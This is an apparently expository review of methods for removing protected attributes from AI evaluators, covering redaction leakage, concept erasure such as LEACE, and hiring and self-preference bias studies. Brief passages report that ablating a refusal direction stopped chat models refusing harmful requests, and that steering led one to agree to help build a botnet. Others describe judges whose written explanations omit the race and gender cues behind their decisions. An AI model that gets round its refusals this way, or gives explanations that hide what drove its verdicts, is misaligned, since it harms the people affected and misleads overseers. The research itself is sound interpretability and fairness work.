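The researchers deleted the personal details, removed the name wherever else it appeared and made job titles gender-neutral. For example, they replaced *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, the male and female words for a specialist, with a single combined form. They then trained a simple classifier to guess the gender or ethnicity of the original name from the remaining words, and tested it on profiles it hadn't been trained on. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time for both gender and ethnicity.

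| Model that wrote the résumés | Correct guesses of gender | Correct guesses of ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a word for a specialist that the models used more often in women's résumés. The redaction did not remove it because it is gender-neutral. A redactor could replace all three words with one and repeat the test to see which clues remain.

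The accuracy expected by chance depends on how common each group is. If 80% of applicants are men, a model that always guesses "man" is right 80% of the time without any leakage. The number of cases also matters. With 200 independent cases and two equally common groups, random guessing will often be right 53% of the time but rarely more than 57%.

A result at chance shows only that this guesser failed. The classifier in the German test counted single words, so it could have missed a clue that depends on how words combine. The guesser should be at least as capable as the judge, and a test from 2025 may no longer hold for a judge from 2026. A few people can also be easy to identify even when average accuracy is low, so it helps to ask the guesser how confident it is. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 named the right author 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least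 25%.

A judge that correctly guesses hidden information isn't necessarily biased by it. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, each model's choices had a recognisable pattern, but the judges didn't favour their own when the labels were hidden. To find out whether a clue affects verdicts, researchers can change it and leave everything else the same, as Tan and colleagues did with hobbies and languages. If the clue does affect verdicts but the judge also needs it, as with a paper's topic, deleting it would stop the leak but leave the judge with too little context.

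## How is information removed from inside a model?

Internal removal leaves the prompt intact, so a judge can still read a passage it needs even if the passage also reveals forbidden information. The simplest methods assume that the forbidden information varies along a single direction in the model's activations.

### Editing one direction

Suppose an evaluator has to disregard which of two groups, A and B, an applicant belongs to. If the average activations at one layer are $\mu_A$ for texts about group A and $\mu_B$ for texts about group B, the direction is the difference between them, rescaled to a length of 1:

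$$r=\mu_A-\mu_B,\qquad u=\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

The dot product $v\cdot u$ then measures how far an activation $v$ lies along the direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set this component to zero:

$$v'=v-(v\cdot u)\,u.$$

They did this at every layer and token, which stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests.

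Zeroing treats zero as the neutral value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that typical activations are often far from zero. Their method, affine concept editing, moves the component to a reference value instead. For refusal, they used the average activation for examples without refusal. Race and gender have no such obvious reference, so Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used the midpoint $b$ between the two groups:

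$$b=\frac{\mu_A\cdot u+\mu_B\cdot u}{2},\qquad v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

Suppose a toy model's activations each consist of two numbers. Group A averages (3, 1) and group B averages (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the direction separating the groups is (1, 0), and the midpoint along it is 2. The table shows what each edit does to the activation (3.5, 2).

| Edit | Result | Distance moved | Group averages afterwards |
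|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.5, 2) | 0 | (3, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Zeroing | (0, 2) | 3.5 | (0, 1) and (0, 1) |
| Moving to the midpoint | (2, 2) | 1.5 | (2, 1) and (2, 1) |
| Steering by (−1, 0) | (2.5, 2) | 1 | (2, 1) and (0, 1) |

Zeroing and moving to the midpoint remove the same information, because both make the first number identical across all activations. But the later layers learned to process first numbers of around 1 to 3, so 2 is an ordinary value for them. Zero lies beyond the average of group B, so after zeroing, the model may process every applicant as an extreme member of that group. Moving to the midpoint also changes the activations less. If the groups are equally large, the first number averages 2 across all cases, and the average squared change from zeroing is larger by 2², or 4.

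Zeroing a direction harms some models more than others. When Marshall and colleagues zeroed the refusal direction in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, the model produced strings of meaningless characters, but it wrote coherent text when they used affine editing instead. Karvonen and Marks found in early tests that zeroing the race and gender directions worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because Gemma-3's activations are unusually large.

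Steering, by contrast, leaves the two groups as far apart as before (last row of the table). When Marshall and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B towards refusal, whether it refused still depended on both how strongly they steered it and whether the request was harmful. Affine editing made refusal depend mostly on the setting. At one setting the model agreed to help build a network of hijacked computers, and at another it refused to give career advice.

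An evaluator that favours group A would therefore still favour it after steering, although everyone's scores would change. Strong enough steering could make the evaluator reject every applicant, which would close the gap between groups but leave many verdicts far from those it would give when blinded.

### Removing every linear trace

Deleting one direction may leave other traces of the group. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeated the removal. They trained a linear classifier to predict the forbidden information, deleted the direction it used, trained a new classifier on what remained, and so on. If the classifier in round $i$ has weights $w_i$, that round replaces each activation $v$ with

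$$v-\frac{v\cdot w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}\,w_i.$$

One test of the method used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy was 49.3%.

Repeating the deletion so many times may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that deleting only the difference between the group averages worked about as well against linear classifiers as the repeated deletions, and disturbed the other relations between words less. A classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from that difference because they also depend on how the numbers vary together, so deleting the classifier's direction can leave part of the difference for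 the next classifier to find.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that the groups' average activations are equal if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of the group can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for a prediction halfway between two others is never more than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

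The proof first considers groups with equal average activations. A linear predictor computes a score $w\cdot v+c$, so a group's average score depends only on its average activation, and the groups' average scores are also equal. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with this shared average can't raise the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well. If the average activations differ, a predictor can achieve lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess by giving a little weight to the difference.

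LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change. For two groups, its formula reduces to

$$v'=v-\frac{r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}{r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r}\,r.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers vary equally and are uncorrelated, and the groups are the same size, this is the same as moving to the midpoint.

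Otherwise, LEACE preserves more than the midpoint edit. Suppose that in the toy model the first number tends to be 0.5 higher when the second is 1 higher. The midpoint edit still sets the first number to 2 for everyone. LEACE sets it to the best linear prediction from the second number, so (3.5, 2) becomes (2.5, 2). A linear predictor still can't tell the groups apart, because the second number has the same average in both.

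LEACE removes more dimensions when there are more than two groups, but still few. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase information about 18 parts of speech from a layer of the language model BERT, it removed 17 of the layer's 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds of repeated projection removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

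Karvonen and Marks's edit lacks LEACE's guarantee. They divided each entry of the difference between the averages by its standard deviation, which reduced the damage to Gemma-3. By their formula, the resulting direction no longer points exactly from one average to the other, so the edit brings the averages closer together but doesn't make them equal.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Even a linear rule can sometimes identify the group more often than chance after LEACE, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose three quarters of group A have the value 1 and the rest have −3, while three quarters of group B have −1 and the rest have 3. Both groups average 0, but guessing A for positive values and B for negative ones is right 75% of the time. The rule doesn't improve cross-entropy, because the exceptions lie far enough on the wrong side to cancel out the gains. He, Li and colleagues (2026)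 point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal averages don't rule out better-than-chance ranking either.

Nonlinear predictors can do better still. Suppose half of one group sits at −2 and half at +2, while everyone in the other group sits at 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But squaring the values gives 4 for everyone in the first group and 0 for everyone in the other, which identifies the group exactly. A language model's layers contain nonlinear functions, so they could compute something similar.

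In real data too, a nonlinear classifier can recover information that a linear one can't. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of projection to word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier to chance at predicting gender. A small neural network trained on the projected vectors still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A language model may not use what remains, though. Belrose and colleagues argue that linear methods may be enough in practice, because models seem to represent many concepts linearly.

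Other methods try to remove nonlinear traces as well. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) keep only dimensions in which the groups have similar distributions, not just equal averages. Keeping fewer dimensions made the concept harder to recover but left less room for other information.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a pair of neural networks. An encoder $e$ turns an activation $x$ into a new list of numbers $z$, and a decoder $d$ tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$ and the group label $c$. Because the decoder receives the label separately, $z$ doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises

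$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-d(e(x_i),c_i)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,c),$$

where HSIC measures statistical dependence of any kind, linear or not, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise it. If the decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly and $z$ is fully independent of the group, then $z$ contains everything except the group. But training doesn't guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the group. If it isn't, no method can both keep all of that content and erase the group completely.

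*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information can survive when a concept is perfectly erased. Its method achieves perfect erasure only if the distribution of the activations is known, and that distribution is hard to estimate from a small sample. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor and leave other information undamaged. In the worst case, the activations could hold the information to be removed in encrypted form.

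### Overlapping directions

Removing one concept can damage another if their directions overlap. Let $u_1$ be the direction of a forbidden concept and $u_2$ that of a legitimate one, both of length 1, with dot product $\rho$. If the directions are at right angles, $\rho$ is 0, and if they lie on the same line, it is 1 or −1. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show that zeroing along $u_1$ leaves $u_2$ with a squared length of

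$$1-\rho^2.$$

Deleting $u_1$ by orthogonal projection leaves 64% of the squared length of $u_2$ if their overlap $\rho$ is 0.6, and 19% if it is 0.9. A different linear edit can delete $u_1$ and leave $u_2$ intact, but it must amplify some activations by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or about 2.3 for an overlap of 0.9. If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear edit can delete one and keep the other.

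Samanta and colleagues confirmed this in small networks that represented 16 features using four numbers. Two of the features pointed in opposite directions along the same line. Deleting the direction of one more than doubled the error in reconstructing the other, and LEACE increased that error almost as much.

Overlap also causes problems when there are two forbidden concepts. Karvonen and Marks corrected for race and gender together by adding up the two corrections:

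$$v'=v-\sum_{d}(v\cdot u_d-b_d)\,u_d.$$

If the two directions overlap by $\rho$, the component along the race direction ends up at

$$b_{\text{race}}-\rho\,(v\cdot u_{\text{gender}}-b_{\text{gender}})$$

instead of at its midpoint, so it still varies with gender. Developers can avoid this by first adjusting one direction so that it is at right angles to the other.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can be nearly at right angles to each other. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) shows that this limits the side effects of edits. But near-right angles aren't enough to limit them when two concepts are correlated in the data.

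### Information that goes with merit

Suppose 75% of applicants in group A and 25% in group B are qualified. A fair evaluator gives qualified applicants 4 points more than unqualified ones, whatever their group, so group A averages 2 points more than group B. If LEACE has made the two groups' average activations equal, any score that is a linear function of the activations must have the same average in both groups. The evaluator can stop distinguishing qualified from unqualified applicants, or it can keep the 4-point difference and give members of group A 2 points less than equally qualified members of group B.

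He and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the task and the forbidden attribute are associated, linear erasure across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave linear information about the attribute among cases with the same correct answer. In the example, the 2-point penalty leaves this information because it separates the groups among the qualified.

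One test of LEACE used 19,237 chest X-rays that AI models had converted into lists of numbers. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the information to be removed was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. After LEACE, classifiers that used only the edited numbers detected tubes less well than is possible from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers could still detect the tubes, so LEACE had not removed all the information about them.

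He and colleagues therefore changed what LEACE erases. Their version makes the averages equal separately among patients with a collapsed lung and among patients without one. With this version, linear classifiers regained most of the accuracy they had lost on the diagnosis, and not much more information about tubes leaked among patients with the same diagnosis. The method deliberately leaves in whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about tubes. An employer who wanted to do the same with applicants would need to know which past applicants were really qualified.

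Another way to reduce the conflict is to find the direction in texts where group and merit are unrelated, such as pairs that differ only in the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks found their directions using artificial decisions that Tamkin and colleagues had generated with a language model. Artificial texts still need checking, because Christian and Mazor found that the wording of those decisions also varied with race and gender.

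Erasure can improve results when the forbidden information is mostly a distraction. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) erased information about each document's language from numerical representations of Swiss court summaries. In nearly every case, a search then found the matching summary in another language more often. But according to the paper, an eraser may also remove information that other tasks need.

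### Can later layers bring the information back?

Removing gender from the activations at one layer may not keep it out of later layers. The activations still carry most of what the text contained, such as the word "she" or the name of a women's college, and later layers can compute gender from it again. If the edit covers only some tokens, attention heads can also copy the information from the unedited tokens.

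Some researchers therefore edit every token at every layer. Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, and then fit a new version at each later layer using the already edited activations. They refit because each edit changes what later layers compute, so erasers fitted to the unedited model might miss their target. When they erased information about parts of speech this way, the language model LLaMA 7B's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model evidently relied on the erased information. But a less careful method of erasing it raised the error to 3.24, which shows how easily damage to other information can be mistaken for an effect of removing the concept.

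*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a possible case of rebuilding in Ouro, a model that passes text through the same layers several times. Removing one concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 test answers unchanged. Removing the ten directions that best described each activation left only 6 unchanged. The paper's explanation is that the next pass can reconstruct a concept after a narrow removal. The wider removal probably deleted other content too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concept. But removing ten directions for random words left at least 87% of answers intact, so the number of directions can't explain the damage.

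When researchers remove one component of a model, others often seem to compensate, an effect that *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that some components always counteract a signal, and that they stop when the signal is removed. Suppose a direction adds 5 points to a score and another component subtracts 3 in response. Removing the direction lowers the score by only 2 points, even though the model has rebuilt nothing. A small change in the output is therefore weak evidence that later layers have recovered the information.

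### Checking a removal

The usual check is to train a new probe on the edited activations, since an old probe can fail just because the numbers have changed. If an edit multiplies the first number in the toy model by 0.1, the group averages become 0.3 and 0.1. A probe that still uses a threshold of 2 would put everyone in group B, but a new one with a threshold of 0.2 would do as well as before. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested this kind of shrinking edit. Across three models and seven concepts, probes had a balanced accuracy of 89.3% whether they were trained on the original or the edited activations.

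The probe also needs new data. A linear probe fitted on the same examples as LEACE will be at chance by construction, so its result doesn't show whether the information is removed in other cases. The averages on new data will differ slightly, and by more if the activations have many dimensions and the sample is small. The X-ray and word-vector examples show why a thorough check also includes nonlinear probes and tests among cases with the same correct answer.

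Probes don't show whether the evaluator's verdicts have changed, so researchers also need to compare its verdicts after the removal with those it gives when it never sees the information. Removing random directions as a control shows how much disruption any edit of that size causes. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that steering one concept also affected others, even when their representations inside the model didn't seem to interact. A stronger guarantee of removal doesn't ensure better control over behaviour. In early tests by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE controlled refusal no better than their simpler edit, and often worse.

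Testing only a model's behaviour can also mislead. Samanta and colleagues trained some of their small networks to stop indicating a feature in their output, while keeping the layer that represented it fixed. The output then scored 0.504 at detecting the feature, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised the score to 0.820. The networks still contained the information, and further training of a real model might expose hidden information in a similar way.

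Belrose and colleagues saw bias return after retraining. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and had a classifier predict each person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. The retrained classifier presumably used traces of gender that remained within professions.

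### What does "absent" mean?

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, tested ways of estimating how much a concept affects a model's output. One way is to erase the concept, in this case with LEACE, and see how the output changes. They used LEACE only for medical symptoms, because a symptom such as a headache can be absent. They call erasure "ill-defined" for concepts such as gender, which have no absent state and can only change from one value to another.

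LEACE doesn't need a state in which the attribute is absent, because it only makes the groups' average representations equal. But it is hard to say what an evaluator's verdict means afterwards. The midpoint between the averages for men and women may be a point that no ordinary text produces, and text that doesn't mention gender may lie somewhere else. With several ethnic groups, there is no particular reason to treat the midpoint between two of them as neutral for the others.

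Even for symptoms, erasure poorly predicted what the models would do if a symptom changed. The researchers compared its estimates with the models' answers to pairs of texts generated with different symptoms. The estimates ranked the effects of two changes correctly only 46% of the time. The best method, which looked up similar texts with a different symptom, was correct 75% of the time, although that average covers more models.

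Developers of an evaluator can use the blinded verdict to choose the neutral point. They could average the activations for texts that never mention gender and move the component to that average instead of to the midpoint. An earlier grade is easier to handle in one respect, because prompts without a grade are ordinary. But grades are numbers on a scale rather than two groups. LEACE can handle them, though its guarantee then covers only linear predictors that minimise squared error.

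## Does internal removal work in AI evaluators?

Removing a trait from an evaluator's activations is useful only if it improves the verdicts. The most thorough test so far is the 2025 hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, who edited race and gender out of four open-weight models and checked which candidates the models chose to interview.

### Race and gender in hiring

The researchers took 111 real résumés from IT workers and made four versions of each, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. A model then decided whether to offer each candidate an interview. Nothing else differed between the versions, so any gap in interview rates between the groups came from the names and pronouns. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring.

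The instructions seemed to work with short prompts, as they had for Tamkin and colleagues. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. The table shows the racial gap in percentage points when the company was Meta, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black candidates.

| Model | Short prompt | With company details | With company details, after editing |
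|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

Under a single instruction, the gap reached 15 points. The models also favoured women over men, usually by less.

Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of about 7 to 9 points when given the same company details. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer cut Gemini's gap from 8 points to almost nothing, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back to 7. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and then reintroduce it by adding an ordinary requirement.

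Meta's page contained language about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favour Black candidates, but the gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted that language. Other models are also commonly biased in the same direction. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models with up to 235 billion parameters on candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. These effects were much weaker in the same models before that training.

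To remove race and gender, Karvonen and Marks moved the activations to the midpoint between groups, at every token and every layer. They had found the race and gender directions using the short artificial scenarios written for Tamkin and colleagues' study, but the edit still worked on very different prompts, which combined a résumé with a page about company culture. Averaged over the four instructions, gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. Under single instructions they were sometimes larger, up to 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender, both in Gemma-3 12B. With 222 pairs of résumés per comparison, a gap of 4.5 points amounts to ten interviews.

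The edit also worked when the model had to infer race. The researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black, while Georgetown and Emory, in the same cities, are mostly white. Two of the models favoured Howard and Morehouse by 7.6 points. After editing, Mistral favoured Georgetown and Emory by 1 point, and Gemma-3 12B favoured them by 2.

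In theory, this is internal removal's advantage over blinding. College names also carry information about prestige, so race may not explain the whole original gap. But an edit built from racial differences in unrelated scenarios closed the gap, which suggests race explains much of it. That evidence would be stronger if repeating the edit with random directions did not close the gap.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither check found a mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning at length, had changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. None of those explanations mentioned identity either. For one military IT specialist's résumé, the reason given for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her skills would transfer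 to a private company, while one reason given for rejecting "Todd Baker" was that he had never worked at a modern technology company. Judge models' explanations similarly omit other cues that affect their decisions.

Internal removal lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that tests general knowledge across dozens of subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The two Gemma-3 models were also the ones that stopped giving valid answers when the researchers set the directions to zero instead of to the midpoint.

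### Did the edited models give blinded verdicts?

Equal interview rates for two groups don't show that the model chose the same people it would have chosen if it had never seen their names. The rates for each group, again with Meta's details, are a reason to doubt that it did.

| Model | White, before editing | Black, before editing | White, after editing | Black, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
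| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 46% | 33% | 33% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48% | 59% | 67% | 67% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81% | 85% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |

After the edit, Gemma-2 27B's rate fell between its two original rates, as expected if the edit removed only the effect of race. Mistral closed the gap by selecting fewer Black candidates for interviews. Gemma-3 12B accepted more candidates from every group. When the company was General Motors and the prompt called for the top 10% of candidates, its acceptance rate rose from 59% to 74%.

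Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in overall rates mainly reflect the correction of bias. For Gemma-3 12B that is hard to accept. The researchers don't report how often each model would have interviewed the same people with no name or pronouns on the résumé, but that rate sets a limit on how good the edited verdicts can be. If $\bar v$ is the average verdict after the edit and $\bar b$ the average blinded verdict, the distance from the blinded verdict satisfies

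$$D \ge |\bar v-\bar b|.$$

If Gemma-3 12B's blinded rate is between the unedited model's two rates, 48% and 59%, then the edited model, at 67%, gives the wrong decision on at least 8% of résumés. If the blinded rate is halfway between them, the minimum error rate is 13% for the edited model and only 5% for the unedited one. The edit could therefore have closed the gap while moving the verdicts further from the blinded ones, as instructions did for GPT-4.1. But any name may make this model stricter, in which case its blinded rate could be near 67%.

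Nobody seems to have checked whether internal removal works in AI evaluators, although it would be easy. The templates Christian and Mazor used come from the same scenarios as Karvonen and Marks's directions, and one of the models they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, is open-weight. Researchers could apply the edit to Qwen, rerun the templates and see whether its verdicts move closer to the blinded ones.

### Why did an earlier study find less?

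A few months earlier, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had removed only about half of a small model's racial bias. They asked Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to decide whether to admit or hire invented applicants to universities and jobs. Each profile listed a few qualifications, such as grades and recommendation letters, and a name that suggested one of four races. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names.

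Instructions failed badly. Gemma's hiring bias more than doubled when it was told not to discriminate, and it rejected everyone when told that fairness was "very important". Llama accepted nearly everyone when given the same instructions.

To find where Gemma represented race, the researchers looked for a part of its activations that, when copied from one applicant to another, produced the same decision as changing the name. The best part they found, which had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, did this 85% of the time. Replacing its contents with the average over all races cut the bias by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. For Llama, the same edit cut bias by 32% in admissions and failed in hiring.

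Some of the difference from the later study comes from the measure. Nguyen and Tan took each profile $i$, calculated the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the four yes-or-no decisions (1 or 0) it received under the four races, and averaged over the $N$ profiles:

$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i.$$

The case-by-case score counts every profile on which race changes the decision, whichever race benefits. In a group gap, cases that favor different races can cancel out. In Gemma's hiring decisions, the largest gap between any two races fell 80%, from 7.5 points to 1.5, while the case-by-case score fell by only 38%. Karvonen and Marks's results might also look less impressive on this score. In admissions, however, both measures fell by 57%, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

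Where the edit is made probably matters too. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token of the prompt, so later layers could copy the name's influence back from earlier tokens. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, so there was no unedited token or layer to copy from.

Their edit was also far narrower, using one direction for each trait. Deleting the 500 dimensions instead of averaging them made Gemma reject every job applicant, as did deleting 500 random dimensions. A model that rejects everyone gets a perfect bias score of zero, so Nguyen and Tan also reported acceptance rates.

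The edit may have transferred poorly because of how the dimensions were found. A search for whatever changes the decision in one prompt format can pick up features of that format. Editing the dimensions found in admissions cut the bias by 63% in hiring, where the prompt had similar wording. But when the same admissions profile was written as a bulleted list, the edit lowered acceptance from about 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit helped no more than averaging the layer's entire activation across applicants. Karvonen and Marks instead took simple averages over many scenarios and all tokens, which should tie the direction less closely to any one format.

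Finally, their models were four to fourteen times larger, and larger models may represent race more consistently. No experiment has tested these explanations separately. Applying the midpoint edit to Gemma 2B would be a good start, because it would keep the model and the measure the same.

### Pushing a judge away from its own writing

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference by intervening on the judge model's internals. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. Three other models served as reference judges. The researchers called Llama's vote for its own summary justified if the reference judges also preferred that summary, and unjustified if most of them preferred the other.

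Their main method was steering. They averaged the activations from examples of biased votes and from examples of unbiased ones, subtracted the biased average from the unbiased one, and added the resulting vector to one layer whenever the model judged. In a second method, they learned the vector by trial and error from fewer examples. For comparison, they also fine-tuned Llama on the reference judges' choices. The first two rows below are for imaginary judges. The others show the share of Llama's original votes that each method reversed.

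| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge that loses only its bias | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A judge that always votes for the other | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Learned vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
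| Learned vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The next column shows that, with the averaged vector, Llama behaved much more like a judge that always votes for the other summary than like one that had merely lost its bias, so the 97% does not indicate a near-complete cure. This is because steering adds the same vector in every case, whether or not the model's preference was justified, and does nothing to make authorship harder to recognize. The vector may even represent the vote itself rather than authorship. It is the difference between the biased and unbiased examples, so if the unbiased ones were mostly votes for GPT-3.5 and the biased ones were votes for Llama, subtracting one from the other gives a direction for the vote.

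If the three kinds of vote were equally common, the averaged vector with hidden authors would correct 97 of every 300 votes and spoil 110. Fine-tuning would correct 49 and spoil 19, but it had the advantage of training on all three kinds.

Some of the 97 might not be corrections either. People who checked the reference judges' decisions agreed with 80% overall but with only 44% of those on Llama's supposedly unjustified votes, so they sided with Llama in more than half of these cases.

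The researchers also tried a prompt that warned the judge about self-preference and told it to choose its own summary only if it was objectively better. According to the paper's table, the prompt reversed 0% of the mistaken votes, 100% of the justified ones and 88% of those in the third column, which is hard to believe. The last two figures are more likely the shares of votes that stayed the same, in which case the prompt did almost nothing. Only the 0% is safe to use, since the paper's text repeats it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) also found that telling models to be unbiased helped only modestly, with some effect on GPT-4o and none on Gemini.

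Real removal would require finding the direction in the judge's activations that separates "I wrote this" from "someone else wrote this" and making it uninformative. Part of the problem would remain, because judges also recognise their own answers by the opinions in them, as Mahbub and Feng found.

### Labels and other reviewers' opinions

Steering can also show whether a direction affects a verdict, even when it is a poor remedy. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used it this way for cues that are much more like an earlier grade. They had seven judge models score answers from 1 to 10, then added cues such as a label saying that GPT-2 wrote the answer, a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful, or a remark that its author was an extremist. Unfavourable cues lowered scores in all seven judges, by an average of 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

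The reviewers' opinion had the largest effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered an answer's score by 1.56 points. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered its score, by almost half a point. Kapetanovic and colleagues similarly found that the mere presence of earlier scores made a judge stricter.

In three open-weight judges with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers found a direction for each cue by comparing activations with and without it. Adding the direction for an unfavourable cue to an answer without the cue lowered the score, as the cue had. Subtracting it from an answer with the cue brought the score close to its original level. Random vectors of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different cue had roughly half the effect, so the cues' representations partly overlap.

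Xu and colleagues call this a causal probe and don't propose it as a way to correct judges, for good reason. They subtracted the vector from answers whose scores they knew had fallen by at least two points. In ordinary use, a judge scores answers both with and without the cue, and subtracting the vector from an answer without it would probably inflate the score. The right strength also varied more than thirtyfold between cues. Moving the activations to a reference value, as in the hiring study, would avoid both problems, but this hasn't been tested on these cues.

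The directions are already useful for predicting which scores a cue will lower. On three new sets of questions, a simple classifier using them ranked an affected case above an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text. A developer could use these predictions to choose which cases to edit by hand and judge again.

### Is it better than a good prompt?

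Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, compared steering with instructions on tests of stereotyping. One test, BBQ, includes a question about which of two men, David Li or Timothy Schneider, was driving a car that the police had stopped. The text doesn't identify the driver, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Mistral 7B answered that it was David Li, but gave the right answer after steering.

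| Method | Average on BBQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes | 61.1% | 34.4% |
| Steering | 65.0% | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 58.3% | 27.3% |

Steering did better than the instruction on seven of the eight traits, but the instruction did better on religion, by almost eight points. Surprisingly, the instruction also lowered the score by 16 points on an exam that has little to do with stereotypes, perhaps because it made the model less likely to commit to an answer. Steering may have had a little of the same effect, which could account for some of its gain on BBQ. Half of the questions in BBQ have no determinable answer, so any push towards "can't answer" raises the score on those.

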